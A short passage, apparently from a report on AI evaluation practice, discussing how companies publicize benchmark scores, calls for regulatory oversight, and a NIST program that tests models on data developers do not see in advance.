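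A company that announces a score in a press release doesn't have to follow any of this advice. Melanie Mitchell, one of Burnell's co-authors, acknowledged in the Santa Fe Institute's *Rethinking how we report AI research* that changing publication practices can't do everything, because so much AI development takes place in industry. She raised the possibility of regulatory approval like that for medical products. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says that evaluation results increasingly reach insurers and regulators, and asks NIST to take non-technical readers into account.

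An independent body can also run the tests itself and control what it publishes. NIST started such a program in 2026, using test data that developers don't see in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The program will initially cover models that process images as well as text. A discourse suite would need a similar arrangement, with new items and new human judgments.
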